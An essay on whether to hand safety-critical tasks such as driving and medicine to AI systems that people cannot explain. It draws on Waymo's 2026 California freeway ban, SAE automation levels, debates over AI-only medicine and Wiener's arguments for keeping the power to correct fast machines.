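# Handing safety-critical control to machines that people no longer understand

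## What it means to hand over control

Handing over control means letting a machine decide and act without a person approving each action. Driverless airport shuttles have done this for decades, on fixed routes behind barriers. Newer machines work in open and crowded surroundings, perform some tasks better than people do, and reach their decisions by methods that even their makers cannot follow step by step. This matters most in safety-critical tasks, such as driving, flying and prescribing drugs, where an error can kill or seriously injure people or cause comparable damage. In these tasks, people have usually wanted both good results and someone who understands the work well enough to catch mistakes, but it is no longer certain that they can have both.

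Driverless taxis are an everyday example of this difficulty. Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 3,000 cars in early 2026 and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), put the cars' rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below that of human drivers. But no one aboard can explain why the car changed lanes when it did, or intervene if it chose badly. If the 68% figure holds, a city that allows the cars will have fewer crashes than one that keeps them out, but its passengers and pedestrians will be exposed to cars that no one present can correct, with no driver to answer for a crash.

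Waymo's fleet has a crash rate well below the human one, but it also has a recurring fault around roadworks that earlier corrections had not fixed. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing collided. On November 6, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to force it to slow down. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

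### Degrees of handing over

A machine can take over more or less of a task. At the low end it gives advice, as when a program marks a shadow on a scan and the doctor weighs the mark with the other evidence before making the diagnosis. With a human in the loop, the machine makes the decision but a person must approve it before it takes effect, as when a pump calculates a dose and waits for a nurse to confirm it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene. At the high end, the machine acts with nobody watching. Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, an essay for general readers, distinguishes "in" from "on" by who can start an action.

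Some tasks leave no time for a person to approve each action. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 55 metres in the two seconds that a person might need to approve a swerve. Keeping a human in the loop is therefore impractical in driving, and the scale of automation runs from systems that help the driver, through systems that the driver watches, to systems that need no driver. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, divides this scale into six levels. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the same levels in plainer words.

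| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Warns, or steps in for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or manages speed, continuously | Drives and supervises |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and manages speed | Watches the road, supervises and corrects |
| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving under set conditions and calls for help when it cannot go on | Need not watch, but must take over when called |
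| 4, high automation | Does all the driving under set conditions and, if it cannot go on, brings the car to a safe stop | Rides |
| 5, full automation | Does all the driving wherever a typical driver could | Rides |

Level 2 systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' SuperCruise, are on sale to the public and are the closest match to a human on the loop. Waymo's cars are at Level 4. Level 5 cars do not yet exist, according to IIHS. The largest step is from Level 3 to Level 4, because it removes the last human duty. A Level 3 system still needs a person ready to take over, and the moments left to that person tend to be the ones that need the most skill, which is an old irony of automation.

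SAE International's levels describe the role that the maker designed for the person, whether or not the person fills it. A Level 3 car is still Level 3 when the person who is supposed to take over has fallen asleep, so the level doesn't show whether a human backup is present. A higher level also doesn't mean a better system. Systems at every level up to 4 are designed for certain conditions (roads, weather, speeds, times of day), and an airport shuttle on a walled track can reach Level 4 more easily than a car on open roads in the rain can reach Level 3. How much control people have handed over depends on both the role and the conditions. California's order, for example, reduced the roads Waymo's cars could use but left the cars at Level 4.

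"No human" also needs qualifying, because people assist driverless taxis remotely. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026, roughly one for every 43 cars. They answer requests from cars that meet something they cannot handle, rather than monitoring the cars continuously, and the driving system can use or reject their answers. In an example from SAE International, a car stops before a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. Here the person advises and the machine decides, the reverse of the doctor's scan. Only a specialised team in the United States could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven American operators about their remote staff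 in February 2026, argued that remote assistance needs far stricter safeguards when a car has no safety driver than when it has a human backup at the wheel.

### What counts as understanding a machine

The complaint that nobody understands these machines can mean several things, some of them false. Engineers know the design of a system they have built: which sensors it carries, how its parts fit together, what data they trained it on and for what purpose. They and outsiders can also know its track record, meaning its measured results in tests or in use. Often, though, nobody can explain a single decision, such as why this car pulled out to pass a patrol vehicle on this stretch of Interstate 280. An explanation would have to give reasons that a person could follow and dispute. A system is opaque if nobody, including its designers, can give such reasons for its individual decisions.

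A system is opaque when nobody understands it, including experts. Few people could explain an automatic gearbox, but it isn't opaque in this sense, because mechanics understand it and everyone else can rely on them.

The cause is how engineers make such systems. In an older kind of program, somebody writes the rules, such as that a car must brake if the light is red. When the program goes wrong, a programmer can trace the error to the rule that caused it. A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, has no such list of rules. It consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, a number called a parameter. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the parameters little by little until the outputs come closer to the right ones. Engineers choose the examples and write the procedure that adjusts the parameters, but nobody writes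 the parameters themselves, and the most powerful systems contain trillions of them.

An engineer can print out every parameter and every step of the arithmetic behind a network's decision. But a single parameter means little by itself, and the decision depends on a great many of them together, so even a complete record does not contain the kind of reason a court or a grieving family would want. This is true even of networks with far fewer than trillions of parameters. Engineers can learn something by replaying a scene with one thing changed, such as adding another traffic cone. If the car then stops, they know the cone mattered in that scene, but they do not have a rule that covers the next road closure. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, are looking for more general rules.

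The essay in Scientific American concludes too quickly from all this that AI lacks the predictability that trust requires. An insurer can price fire insurance without knowing which houses will burn down. Similarly, tens of millions of driverless miles let researchers estimate how often the cars crash without explaining any one crash. A passenger deciding whether to get in may reasonably care more about that rate than about why the car makes each turn.

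However, a rate applies only to the conditions that produced it, which is where the missing explanations start to matter. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 because of trouble with construction zones, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. It resumed the rides later in the year, Potter reports, and in November three cars drove into the closure near Burlingame. People who can explain a fault can check whether a correction has removed its cause and work out where else the fault is likely to appear, but if they have only the record, they must run more tests or wait.

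### What counts as control

SAE International discourages using the word "control" on its own because it has too many technical, legal and popular meanings. It also warns that saying a driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that humans have no authority left. The warning is a good one, because people can lose one kind of control and keep others. The word covers at least three powers: setting the goal, judging a decision, and stopping or reversing it.

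Setting the goal means deciding what the machine should achieve. The passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination, and SAE International treats whether, when and where to go as the user's decisions, separate from the driving task. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Power over things is not enough by itself, since, as they point out, a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry even after a great harvest. It is not always needed either, since by their definition a passenger who dozes off and wakes up at the right address had control of the trip. The definition also requires that whoever is in control can change the goal, and that something in the arrangement notices when things go wrong and acts on it.

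Judging a decision means telling whether a particular choice is good, early enough for the judgment to matter. This does not always require an explanation. The officer on Interstate 280 could tell that the car should not be passing without knowing how neural networks work, because the officer could see the whole situation and knew the rule. But some machines outperform people because they pick up or combine signs that people miss, and a person who disagrees with such a machine has no easy way to tell which of them is wrong.

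Override is the power to stop or reverse a decision. A car without a steering wheel may have an emergency lever that a passenger can pull to make the driving system pull over or stop in its path. In a car that people can also drive, a Level 4 system may delay handing back the wheel. SAE International gives the example of a convoy moving at high speed with small gaps between the vehicles, where a human driver might be unable to cope and the system would first steer out of the line. In both cases the person makes a request and the machine carries it out. Reversing a decision is harder than stopping one, and although a doctor can withdraw a drug after one bad dose, nobody can undo a collision.

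Different people hold these powers over Waymo's cars. Passengers choose the destination. Remote assistants advise a car when it requests help. A patrol officer slowed one car by driving in front of it. The DMV took every driverless Waymo off California's freeways, and the company then voluntarily suspended its freeway rides in other states. To do this, the DMV needed a record of incidents and the legal power to act on it, not an explanation of the cars' decisions. It can keep the cars off freeways until Waymo proves that they can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. But the order came six days after the cars entered the closure. Such an order protects people who encounter the cars later, but not the road crew already in front of them. Nobody had the job of judging the cars' choices in the seconds when that would have helped.

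### One machine, or technology as a whole

Chin and colleagues argue that whether people are in control depends on which people and what level of control is meant. Losing control at a lower level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. For example, Waymo's passengers have given up the steering, but Californians, through their regulator, still decide where the cars may go. Handing over control therefore raises two questions: whether people should accept a particular system for a particular task, and whether a society should let its technology as a whole outgrow its ability to control it.

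The two questions call for different evidence. For one system in one task, people can compare its results with those of human drivers, pilots or doctors, examine its failures, and withdraw it if it disappoints. California could close its freeways to Waymo with little disruption because nearly everyone there still travels by other means. The larger question is what happens after many decisions to hand over control, each sensible when it was made. If most people had stopped driving, the same order would strand much of the state, and a regulator might hesitate to give it. The essay in Scientific American also warns that AI systems nested inside other AI systems may come to act too fast for anyone to step in, leaving people no choice but to trust them. All of this could happen even if the machines did not seek power and were not very clever. Chin and colleagues hold that people can lose control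 simply because AI disrupts the arrangements they rely on to meet their needs, without any AI gaining that control.

A person can therefore welcome driverless taxis and still consistently oppose making society dependent on machines it cannot withdraw. It is less clear that a society can keep approving individual systems like the taxi without eventually accepting that dependence.

There are three competing positions on handing safety-critical control to machines that people don't understand. The first is that people should accept whichever performs the task better, human or machine, because saving lives matters more than being able to explain how it was done. The second is that no machine should control a safety-critical task unless people can judge its decisions and stop it, even if it gets better results than they do. The third is that a machine may take over only under certain conditions,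 such as a proven record in the setting where it will work and a reliable way for people to take back control.

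## The case for accepting the safer machine

People who would accept the safer machine do not deny that an explanation of its decisions would be welcome. They deny that the explanation is worth anybody's life. Their argument has four premises:

1. When errors in a task can kill, people should give the task to whoever will harm the fewest, unless something weighty counts against it.
2. In some tasks, measurements show that a machine harms fewer people than human workers do.
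3. A missing explanation injures nobody by itself. If it leads to injuries, the measurements will include them.
4. Keeping the human worker therefore costs lives, and the measurements show roughly how many.

They conclude that people should give such a machine the task even if nobody can explain its decisions.

Refusing a safer machine leads to avoidable deaths that are easy to overlook. Someone killed by a driverless car can be named, and the family can sue, but if a city keeps the cars out, nobody can say which of its later road deaths they would have prevented. The harm is sometimes easier to trace in medicine, because a hospital can run a program over old scans and identify the patients whose tumours its doctors missed.

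### A surgeon that cannot explain itself

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described on Twitter a cancer patient who must choose between "a black box AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works", which cures 90% of patients, and a human surgeon, who cures 80%. He asked, "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" In his example, a ban would deny a cure to ten of every 100 patients.

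The AI researcher Kate Crawford answered, "Let's talk about the 10%." Perhaps the AI had learned from data with too many white men and did consistently worse for women and Black patients. Suppose 80 of the 100 patients resemble the AI's training cases and 20 do not. The human surgeon cures 80% of each group, or 64 patients in the larger group and 16 in the smaller. The AI cures 78 of the 80 but only 12 of the 20. Its overall rate is still 90%, but a patient from the smaller group has a 60% chance of being cured by the AI and an 80% chance with the human. A hospital that sent the smaller group to the human surgeon and the rest to the AI would cure 94 patients.

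*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, an essay on the two tweets, takes Crawford's point further and considers whether the two surgeons fail on the same patients. Hinton's percentages leave this open. They fit all of these cases:

| Out of 100 patients | Either would cure | Only the AI would cure | Only the human would cure | Neither would cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI fails only where the human also fails | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
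| Their failures are unrelated | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| They never fail on the same patient | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The AI cures ten more patients than the human surgeon in every row. If both fail only on the most severe tumours and the AI can treat more of these, no patient is worse off after the switch. But the AI might fail on unusual tumours and the human on small ones. Switching could then save twenty people while ten others miss a cure they would have had, and the hospital would do better to assign each patient to a surgeon by type of tumour than to use one surgeon for everyone.

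Defenders of the safer machine can accept this. A hospital can break down results by type of patient without knowing how the AI works, and can then give each patient to whichever surgeon is safer for that patient. But it is hard to know which breakdown to make. Someone who understood the AI could predict where it would fail, whereas people who have only its results must guess which patient characteristics matter and hope that somebody recorded them. Human surgeons present a similar problem, because their 80% cure rate is an average over many teams with different weaknesses, and some of those teams may well cure more than 90% of their patients.

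Hinton's surgeon example also assumes that the machine's cure rate is already known, but a real machine's performance isn't known in advance. In 2016 Hinton said that training new radiologists was unnecessary because he expected neural networks to outperform them within five years. According to The Decoder, he later admitted that his prediction had been too quick, and that AI was making radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them.

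### Medicine without explanations

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put accuracy before explanation. He starts from the view, which goes back to ancient Greece, that real experts can explain why their methods work. Structural engineers, for example, know what loads a bridge must carry and how its materials behave, so they can justify a design to people who will never build one, and those people can hold them to account. London thinks this is a good standard for bridges, where the causes are well known, but a poor one for medicine, where they often are not.

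Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still unsure why it works. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to use bad treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

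London adds that doctors' own judgement is opaque. Patients are often older than the people in trials, or have more illnesses at once. Doctors adjust for this from experience, and it may be unclear what they drew on or whether an equally qualified colleague would decide the same way. They can give reasons afterwards, but those reasons may not be what produced the decision. A hospital that rejects a machine for its opacity may therefore be relying on doctors' judgement that is also opaque and gives worse results. London concludes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy.

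The comparison with drugs has limits. Doctors gathered a century of evidence about aspirin, a single unchanging molecule, while the makers of an AI system may alter it every few months. Doctors who prescribe lithium without knowing how it works also still decide who gets it and when to stop. The history of medicine therefore gives more support to using a treatment nobody can explain than to letting a system nobody can explain choose the treatment.

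A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia became a standard example of the danger. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that it was more accurate than the alternatives, but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than patients in general. Pneumonia is more dangerous for people with asthma, but those in the data had survived because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the ratings to decide who could go home, asthmatics might have died. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that people could read and correct by hand.

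London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die given the usual care, which was the question its data could answer. A hospital could use those predictions to find patients for whom the usual care falls short. The data could not show who would die without intensive care, so nobody should use the network to decide who needs it. London would test each machine on the exact decision it will make and confine it to that decision, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. London also wants trials, before a machine goes into use, that compare it with standard care on results that matter to patients.

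This identifies the error correctly, but somebody still has to notice it. More records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatics in those records had gone to intensive care too. A trial with patients could have exposed it, at some risk to the asthmatics who took part. A doctor could have spotted the odd rating for asthma in a readable model before any patient was at risk. Explanations can therefore save lives by helping people catch errors that the usual test data share, a benefit that London underrates.

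### From accuracy to health

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, grant that examples like aspirin and lithium are reasons not to reject opaque systems altogether. But they dispute the inference that more accurate systems will save more lives. A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it, and doctors often don't act on a program's advice. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and people show it even after watching the program do well. It is most common among experts, among people who have seen the program make even a small mistake, and when the program seems opaque.

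Suppose doctors working alone are right in 80 cases out of 100. An opaque program is right in 96, but the doctors follow it only half the time, so they end up right in about 88. A program they understand is right in only 90, but they follow it nine times out of ten, so they end up right in about 89, slightly more than with the more accurate program. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that always preferring the more accurate black box can also be a lethal prejudice.

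The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and explanation a myth. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful measurements, as they often do in medicine, simple models that people can read perform about as well as neural networks. Readable models can even end up more accurate, because their makers can see what went wrong and process the data better next time. Rudin would allow black boxes in high-stakes decisions only if nobody can find a readable model that is equally accurate.

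If Rudin is right about a task, there is no good case for using an opaque machine for it, because a model people can understand would save as many lives. Rudin seems most likely to be right about tasks such as calculating a risk score from age, blood pressure and test results. Rudin also cites image-reading networks that became easier to interpret without losing much accuracy. But driving in traffic and interviewing a patient demand far more than reading an image, and no one has shown that an interpretable model can match today's best systems at either.

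In 2023, Hatherley and colleagues pointed to a lack of evidence that even the most accurate medical AI had made patients healthier. The evidence has since improved. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) writes that randomised trials, which assign patients to different kinds of care by chance, have confirmed that AI helps produce more accurate readings of medical images. But more accurate readings do not necessarily help patients live longer.

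The argument from algorithm aversion is also limited to cases where a machine advises a doctor who may ignore it. If the machine acts alone, there is no doctor to distrust it, and some people now cite the same evidence as a reason to remove the doctor.

### Removing the doctor

In August 2026 four writers made that case in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association: the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla, Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal Khosla, who heads the AI clinic company Curai Health. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that AI already surpasses physicians in at least five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic diseases such as diabetes. They predict that AI working alone could be ready for some, perhaps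 many, kinds of medical work by 2030.

They go further than Hinton, who defended the right to choose the AI surgeon, and argue that a supervising doctor may worsen the results of a better machine. They rely partly on a meta-analysis, a pooled study of many experiments, in which adding a person lowered performance when the machine was better than the person. They also expect the gap between doctors and machines to widen, because doctors who rely on AI may lose skill, as some have in colonoscopy.

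The main comparisons come from Medical Economics and from a second summary, epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026):

| Measure | AI alone | Physicians | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a medical history, share of favourable ratings (Google's AMIE) | 85% | 50% | 159 simulated visits |
| Prescribing appropriate treatment (AMIE) | 90% | 37% | 159 simulated visits |
| Ranking the correct diagnosis first (OpenAI's o3) | 60% | 15.9% | 377 complex cases for the AI, 302 of them for physicians |
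| Median score for diagnostic reasoning (GPT-4) | 92% | 76%, using GPT-4 themselves | Cases based on real patients |
| Median time to the best insulin dose (a voice assistant) | 15 days | More than 56 days | Patients with type 2 diabetes, in a randomised trial |

The differences are large, but only the insulin trial treated real patients, and it measured how quickly they reached the right dose, not how many avoided the harms of diabetes. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which few do in practice. Emanuel and the other writers acknowledge that most of their evidence is simulated. They also make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, and for hands-on work such as surgery and childbirth.

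Two of the essay's four writers would gain if medicine followed its advice. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Their interests matter because readers depend on the writers' judgement about which studies to count, though they don't refute the essay. The four dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies had used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is reasonable. GPT-4 and o3 have also been replaced by newer models, which are generally more capable, so the age of the tests probably makes AI look worse than it now is. The tests' reliance on simulation is a more serious weakness than their age.

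The physician Sumant Ranji attacked this weakness, drawing on hospitals' efforts to improve care. Hospitals often measure processes, he explains in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, such as whether a doctor followed a guideline, in the hope that better processes will lead to healthier patients, but sometimes they don't. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI tool improved doctors' records of their diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatments failed as often as before. This result undermines the habit, common in the JAMA essay's evidence, of treating a better process as better care. Because the tool advised clinicians, however, the trial leaves open what the AI would have achieved alone.

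According to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wired story, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded trials, and that some contradicted the essay's conclusions. He also cited research in which most people struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Whyte said that carrying out a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which is an art, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency room. Better studies could settle the objections to the evidence. The appeal to art is weaker, because someone with chest pain may want a human doctor very much but want to survive even more.

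In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), the physician Robert Wachter published Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply to one of his earlier essays. Their reply addresses the criticism about chatbots, which relied on an Oxford study in which ordinary people described a patient's case to a chatbot. They point out that the participants were not ill themselves, and that one described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache". That is a fair criticism, though AMIE's patients were actors too. A study of 461 real visits gives them better evidence. In it, an AI questioned each patient online and then recommended treatment. The physicians saw the patients and had access to the AI's recommendations, but their own recommendations were worse. This answers the charge that AI does well only when someone has already organized the facts for it, though it does not show which recommendations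 left patients healthier.

Wachter agrees that AI will often beat doctors at diagnosis and treatment decisions when it has the relevant facts, and that doctors sometimes get in the way. But he compares the doctor to a doorman, whose other services may be lost when a building installs an automatic door. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that doormen don't kill anyone, while American doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. Even *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which favours opaque AI where a physician can independently confirm its results, cites an estimate that diagnostic errors contribute to about 10% of patient deaths. If that estimate is close to right, whatever else doctors contribute would have to be very valuable to justify much loss of accuracy.

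According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman hold that a clinician must accept the risk of a treatment decision and answer for what follows, however accurate AI becomes. This objection would remain even if the AI won every trial, because it concerns what patients are owed besides good results.

### When to defer to a machine

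The argument from results also depends on when a person may reasonably believe something that only a machine can work out. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are usually true. Nobody has to trace how it reached the output. Scientists trust microscopes partly because their makers applied the laws of optics, skilled people use them, and other scientists can reject a bad observation. Durán looks for comparable support for an algorithm in its technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the scrutiny of a wider community.

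A good score is therefore not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and it was about 95% accurate. When they shuffled the labels and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the first network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that they still had no justification for calling anyone a criminal based on their face. Nothing outside the test supported the idea that faces reveal criminality, and Durán doubts that the score would hold on a larger and more varied set of people.

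People can trust a machine they cannot explain, but only if they know how its makers built and tested it, and if others can challenge the results. These conditions seriously restrict the case for the safer machine. When they are met, reliability provides reasons for trust that *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes as defeasible, meaning that further evidence can overturn them.

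*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers the view that a reliable machine's verdict should replace the user's own reasons altogether. To see why someone might hold this view, suppose that a machine is right in 90 out of 100 yes-or-no cases, a doctor is right in 80, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 cases, and the machine will be right in 18 of those. A doctor who always follows the machine will be right 90 times, while one who sides with it in a random half of the disagreements will be right about 85 times. To do better than the machine, the doctor must pick out the disagreements in which it is wrong.

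Lange rejects full replacement because people may come to think an impressive machine infallible, may lose the means to notice when it misleads them, and may give up their own reasons without getting any in return. Lange's alternative is to follow the machine by default but hold back in four situations:

- The case lies outside the area in which people have tested the machine.
- Evidence shows that the machine is biased or keeps making the same error.
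- A person or machine of similar reliability disagrees with it.
- The user has a reason that the machine has plausibly not considered.

Waymo's trouble with roadworks is one of the recurring errors, so a passenger could reasonably trust the car on an ordinary street and still refuse to ride through a construction zone. The last situation is harder to recognise in an opaque system. A doctor who knows that a patient takes a drug missing from the records can be sure that the program did not consider it. But if the drug is in the records, the doctor cannot easily tell whether the program ignored it or weighed it better than any doctor would. Lange's rule also requires someone with the knowledge and time to apply it. It is so demanding that, by Lange's estimate, few current systems deserve such default trust.

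### The cost of waiting

A regulator could answer these doubts by waiting until the machine is almost perfect. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the policy institute RAND estimated how many more people would die on American roads as a result. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios. In one, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and become about 90% safer by 2035. In the other, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect.

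| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Years until they cover 80% of miles driven | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison, even though people adopt the later cars faster. The early cars have twenty more years to prevent deaths, and they improve faster because they learn from more driving. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Introducing the cars early saved more lives in the long run in all of them, and in the near term in most.

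In some scenarios the first years still go badly, and even in the others the benefits are uneven. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a careful, sober driver who moves to a car only 10% safer than that average may be taking on more risk. A patient whom only the human surgeon would have cured is likewise worse off with the machine. If the cars are introduced early, some people bear extra risk so that others will be safer later.

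The estimate also relies on cars getting steadily safer as they drive more. Waymo's low crash rate is consistent with that assumption, but in November 2026 its cars were still driving into closed work zones after earlier corrections. More driving may reduce crashes overall without removing a particular fault.

Kalra put the right time to release the cars somewhere between when they were slightly better than the average driver and when they were nearly perfect. Kalra and Groves did not recommend releasing them as soon as they beat the average driver, and Kalra warned that a single crash could cause a backlash that halted the industry and led to the most deaths of all. Kalra's husband was then president of a company developing driverless vehicles, though RAND said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report. The researchers also noted that in 2017 nobody had an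 accepted way to tell whether a particular car was safer than a human driver, a problem their model could not solve. Without such a test, a regulator cannot know when waiting has begun to cause deaths.

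## The case for keeping people able to judge and stop it

People who insist on being able to judge and stop a machine, even one safer than they are, can draw on an early argument by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people might sooner or later understand any machine they built. But machines work faster than people can follow, so people may understand what a machine did only when it is far too late for their criticism to change anything. Wiener concluded that human understanding has to improve as fast as the machine's performance.

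A machine's speed matters most when people have given it the wrong purpose. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another example, from a story by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son, who was killed in factory machinery. If people cannot interfere with a fast machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

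### Samuel's reply

Wiener's article also described programs that learned to play checkers and could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the best known of these programs, answered Wiener in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that it has no will and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, either specified in advance or derived from those by rules the programmer also specified. He concluded that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in".

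In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) still judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified, and complained that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings.

Samuel was right that the machine had no will, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on it having one. The bottle factory causes ruin by doing exactly what its owner told it. Samuel's stronger claim, that nothing comes out of a machine unless somebody put it in, was already doubtful for the checkers program. Samuel chose which features of a position the program could consider, but the program adjusted how much weight to give each of them. Samuel could still read the features and the weights. His claim is even more doubtful for a neural network, because nobody writes its parameters. Waymo's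 cars drove into closed work zones because of choices people at Waymo had made, but none of those people had put that behaviour in.

The reply is still right that people cannot excuse themselves by pointing to the machine's independence, since they chose its goal and decided to release it. It is harder to say what they can fairly be held responsible for. Responsibility is also only one of several reasons people now give for wanting to be able to judge and stop machines, and a reader can accept some of these reasons and reject others.

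### What a good record leaves out

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that it is hard to foresee how a neural network will fail in untested conditions because engineers can test it on examples but cannot look inside to see what it has failed to learn. Someone reading the written rules of a driving program might notice that none of them covers police officers directing traffic by hand. To find the same gap in a network, someone would have to think of that situation first and then test it.

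Some machines also keep learning while they work. Matthias gives the example of lifts in a tall office building that adapt when a week-long conference fills one floor, and again when it ends. They learn by trial and error, so they must make some errors to improve. Their record describes how they behaved before the latest change. Makers can avoid this by fixing a system's parameters before release, but each new version then has a smaller form of the same problem, because part of its record comes from earlier versions.

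None of this justifies an absolute ban on opaque machines. People who favour the safer machine can reply that understanding can mislead too, as it did with radical mastectomy. The two sides disagree about whether understanding would reveal enough of the dangers that testing misses to outweigh the lives a better machine saves in the meantime. The answer will probably differ between tasks.

### The power to correct

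A machine that nobody can correct will repeat its mistakes, so people want someone to be able to stop it. But an overseer can have full power to stop a machine and still lack the information to know when to do so. Wiener compared people in charge of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be healthy but who cannot stand up because they cannot sense the position of their bodies.

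Matthias describes two situations in which a human expert cannot properly supervise a machine. In one, the machine has information that the person lacks, as with flight control that relies on radar. In the other, it handles too many variables too quickly, as in the control of a nuclear power plant. Supervision can also be impractical. Matthias discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images and is meant for poor rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to check every result would be pointless, because the program is needed only where there is no pathologist.

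This is a serious objection to requiring a human in the loop everywhere. The requirement would do the most harm where the machine could help most, because patients there would get no diagnosis at all. A less demanding rule would avoid this problem by having a pathologist in a distant city examine a sample of the results each week, look for patterns of error and withdraw the program if necessary. That would not help the first patient to get a wrong result, but it could protect later ones, much as California's order did with Waymo's cars. Whether a person who watches each decision would do better depends on how often overseers catch errors and how often they add their own.

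### Who answers for the harm

When a machine hurts somebody, the victim usually wants someone to explain what happened, accept blame if it is due and make amends, as well as a repair. Matthias argues that for ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who is responsible, because it gives users control by telling them what the machine will do. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. A user who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

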